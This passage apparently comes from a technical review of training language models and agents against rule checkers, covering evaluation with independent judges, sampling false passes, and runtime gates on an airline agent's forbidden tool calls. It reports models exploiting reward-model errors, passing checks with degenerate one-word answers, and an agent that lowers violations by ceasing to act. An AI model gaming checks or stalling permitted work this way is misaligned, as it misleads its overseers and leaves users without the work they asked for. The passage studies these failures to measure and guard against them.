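The model kept nearly all of its chat ability, as measured by AlpacaEval, but kept less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. CALIF had a similar tradeoff on the same starting model, scoring 29.78% on IFBench, although the two studies used different training and scoring settings.

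Using a single reward-model threshold for all prompts can also fail to separate good passing answers from bad ones. With a threshold of 7, every passing answer to an easy prompt may score above it, while none may on a hard prompt. Training can also exploit the reward model's own errors.

### Measuring with something training did not use

A low violation rate on the training checker is weak evidence that the model follows the intended constraint, because training favours any output that checker accepts. On the digit task, GRPO made failing outputs rare but also eliminated nearly all the correct answers. The rate can also fall because the model stops acting, as Yu's airline agent did.

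Using the same judge for training and evaluation causes a similar problem. Guo and colleagues report that their 7B model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 18.32 to 30.72, but the grader, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had also judged the outputs during training. The smaller gain on FollowBench is better evidence because GPT-4o was the grader.

Even a different judge is not fully independent if it follows the same instructions. Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge that used the same prompt as their quality evaluation. On Tulu 3, the judge's bonus led to higher quality (5.43 compared with 5.23), as expected from training on nearly the same measure. CALIF did better on all nine scores from the other benchmarks with Tulu 3, and on six of the nine with Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode.

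Testing on rules left out of training, as IFBench did with its 58 new constraints, shows whether the model has learned more than the original list. But new rules can have the same gaps as the old ones. A one-word answer such as "config" passes many length and repetition rules, whether or not they appeared in training. The evaluation therefore also needs a different kind of check, such as hidden unit tests, the renamed train problems, or a person who reads the answers.

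A person can estimate how common false passes are by reading a random sample of passing outputs. If 100 passes include no false ones, the true share is below about 3% with 95% confidence. With 300, the limit is about 1%. The sample should come from the trained model, because false passes may have become more common during training. Multiplying the pass rate by the share of passes the reader approves gives the share of all outputs that are acceptable, or a lower bound if the checker also fails some acceptable outputs. Comparing this figure before and after training is much more informative than comparing pass rates.

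For agents, the test should include tasks that require the guarded action, with separate results for each area. Across Yu's three areas, the agent's completion rate on tasks that required changing something was 21.5% before training and 21.1% after. The overall rate barely changed because the rate on office tasks rose from 12.9% to 23.7% in the same run, offsetting the travel agent's failure on calendar tasks.

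### Keeping the checker after training

Training rarely eliminates violations, so a developer who cannot accept any has to keep checking after training. Policy-Verified Self-Training reduced the share of runs in which Yu's gate intervened from 39.2% to 8.8%. With the gate off, 9.2% of the trained agent's runs still contained a forbidden call. On Qwen3-4B, the intervention rate fell from 36.1% to 10.6%. Each of these figures comes from one training run.

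Training also reduces the number of attempts needed to produce a text that passes the checks. A shop that discards failing product descriptions needs ten attempts on average if 10% pass, but only 1.1 if 90% pass. But discarding failures doesn't remove false passes. If a fifth of the passing descriptions describe the wrong product, so will a fifth of the published ones, no matter how many attempts the shop allows.

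Keeping a checker out of training does not close its gaps. Yu's airline experiment shows the value of using two different sets of rules. The live gate applied 10 rules that a program had compiled from the airline's policy, and Yu measured violations with 16 handwritten rules. Yu had also used the handwritten rules to choose the fine-tuned agent's training examples, which were compliant runs by a larger model.

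| Agent | Gate | Booking changes that broke a rule (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | off | 88.5 | 21.7 |
| Untrained | on | 18.6 | 30.0 |
| Fine-tuned | off | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Fine-tuned | on | 7.7 | 30.0 |

The gate alone removed most violations but missed some that the handwritten rules caught. Fine-tuning reduced the remaining share from 18.6% to 7.7% without lowering the number of completed tasks. The improvement may be smaller on new tasks, because the fine-tuning data included runs from half of the 20 test tasks. The same handwritten rules were used to select the training data and measure the result, so the 7.7% does not include violations that those rules miss.
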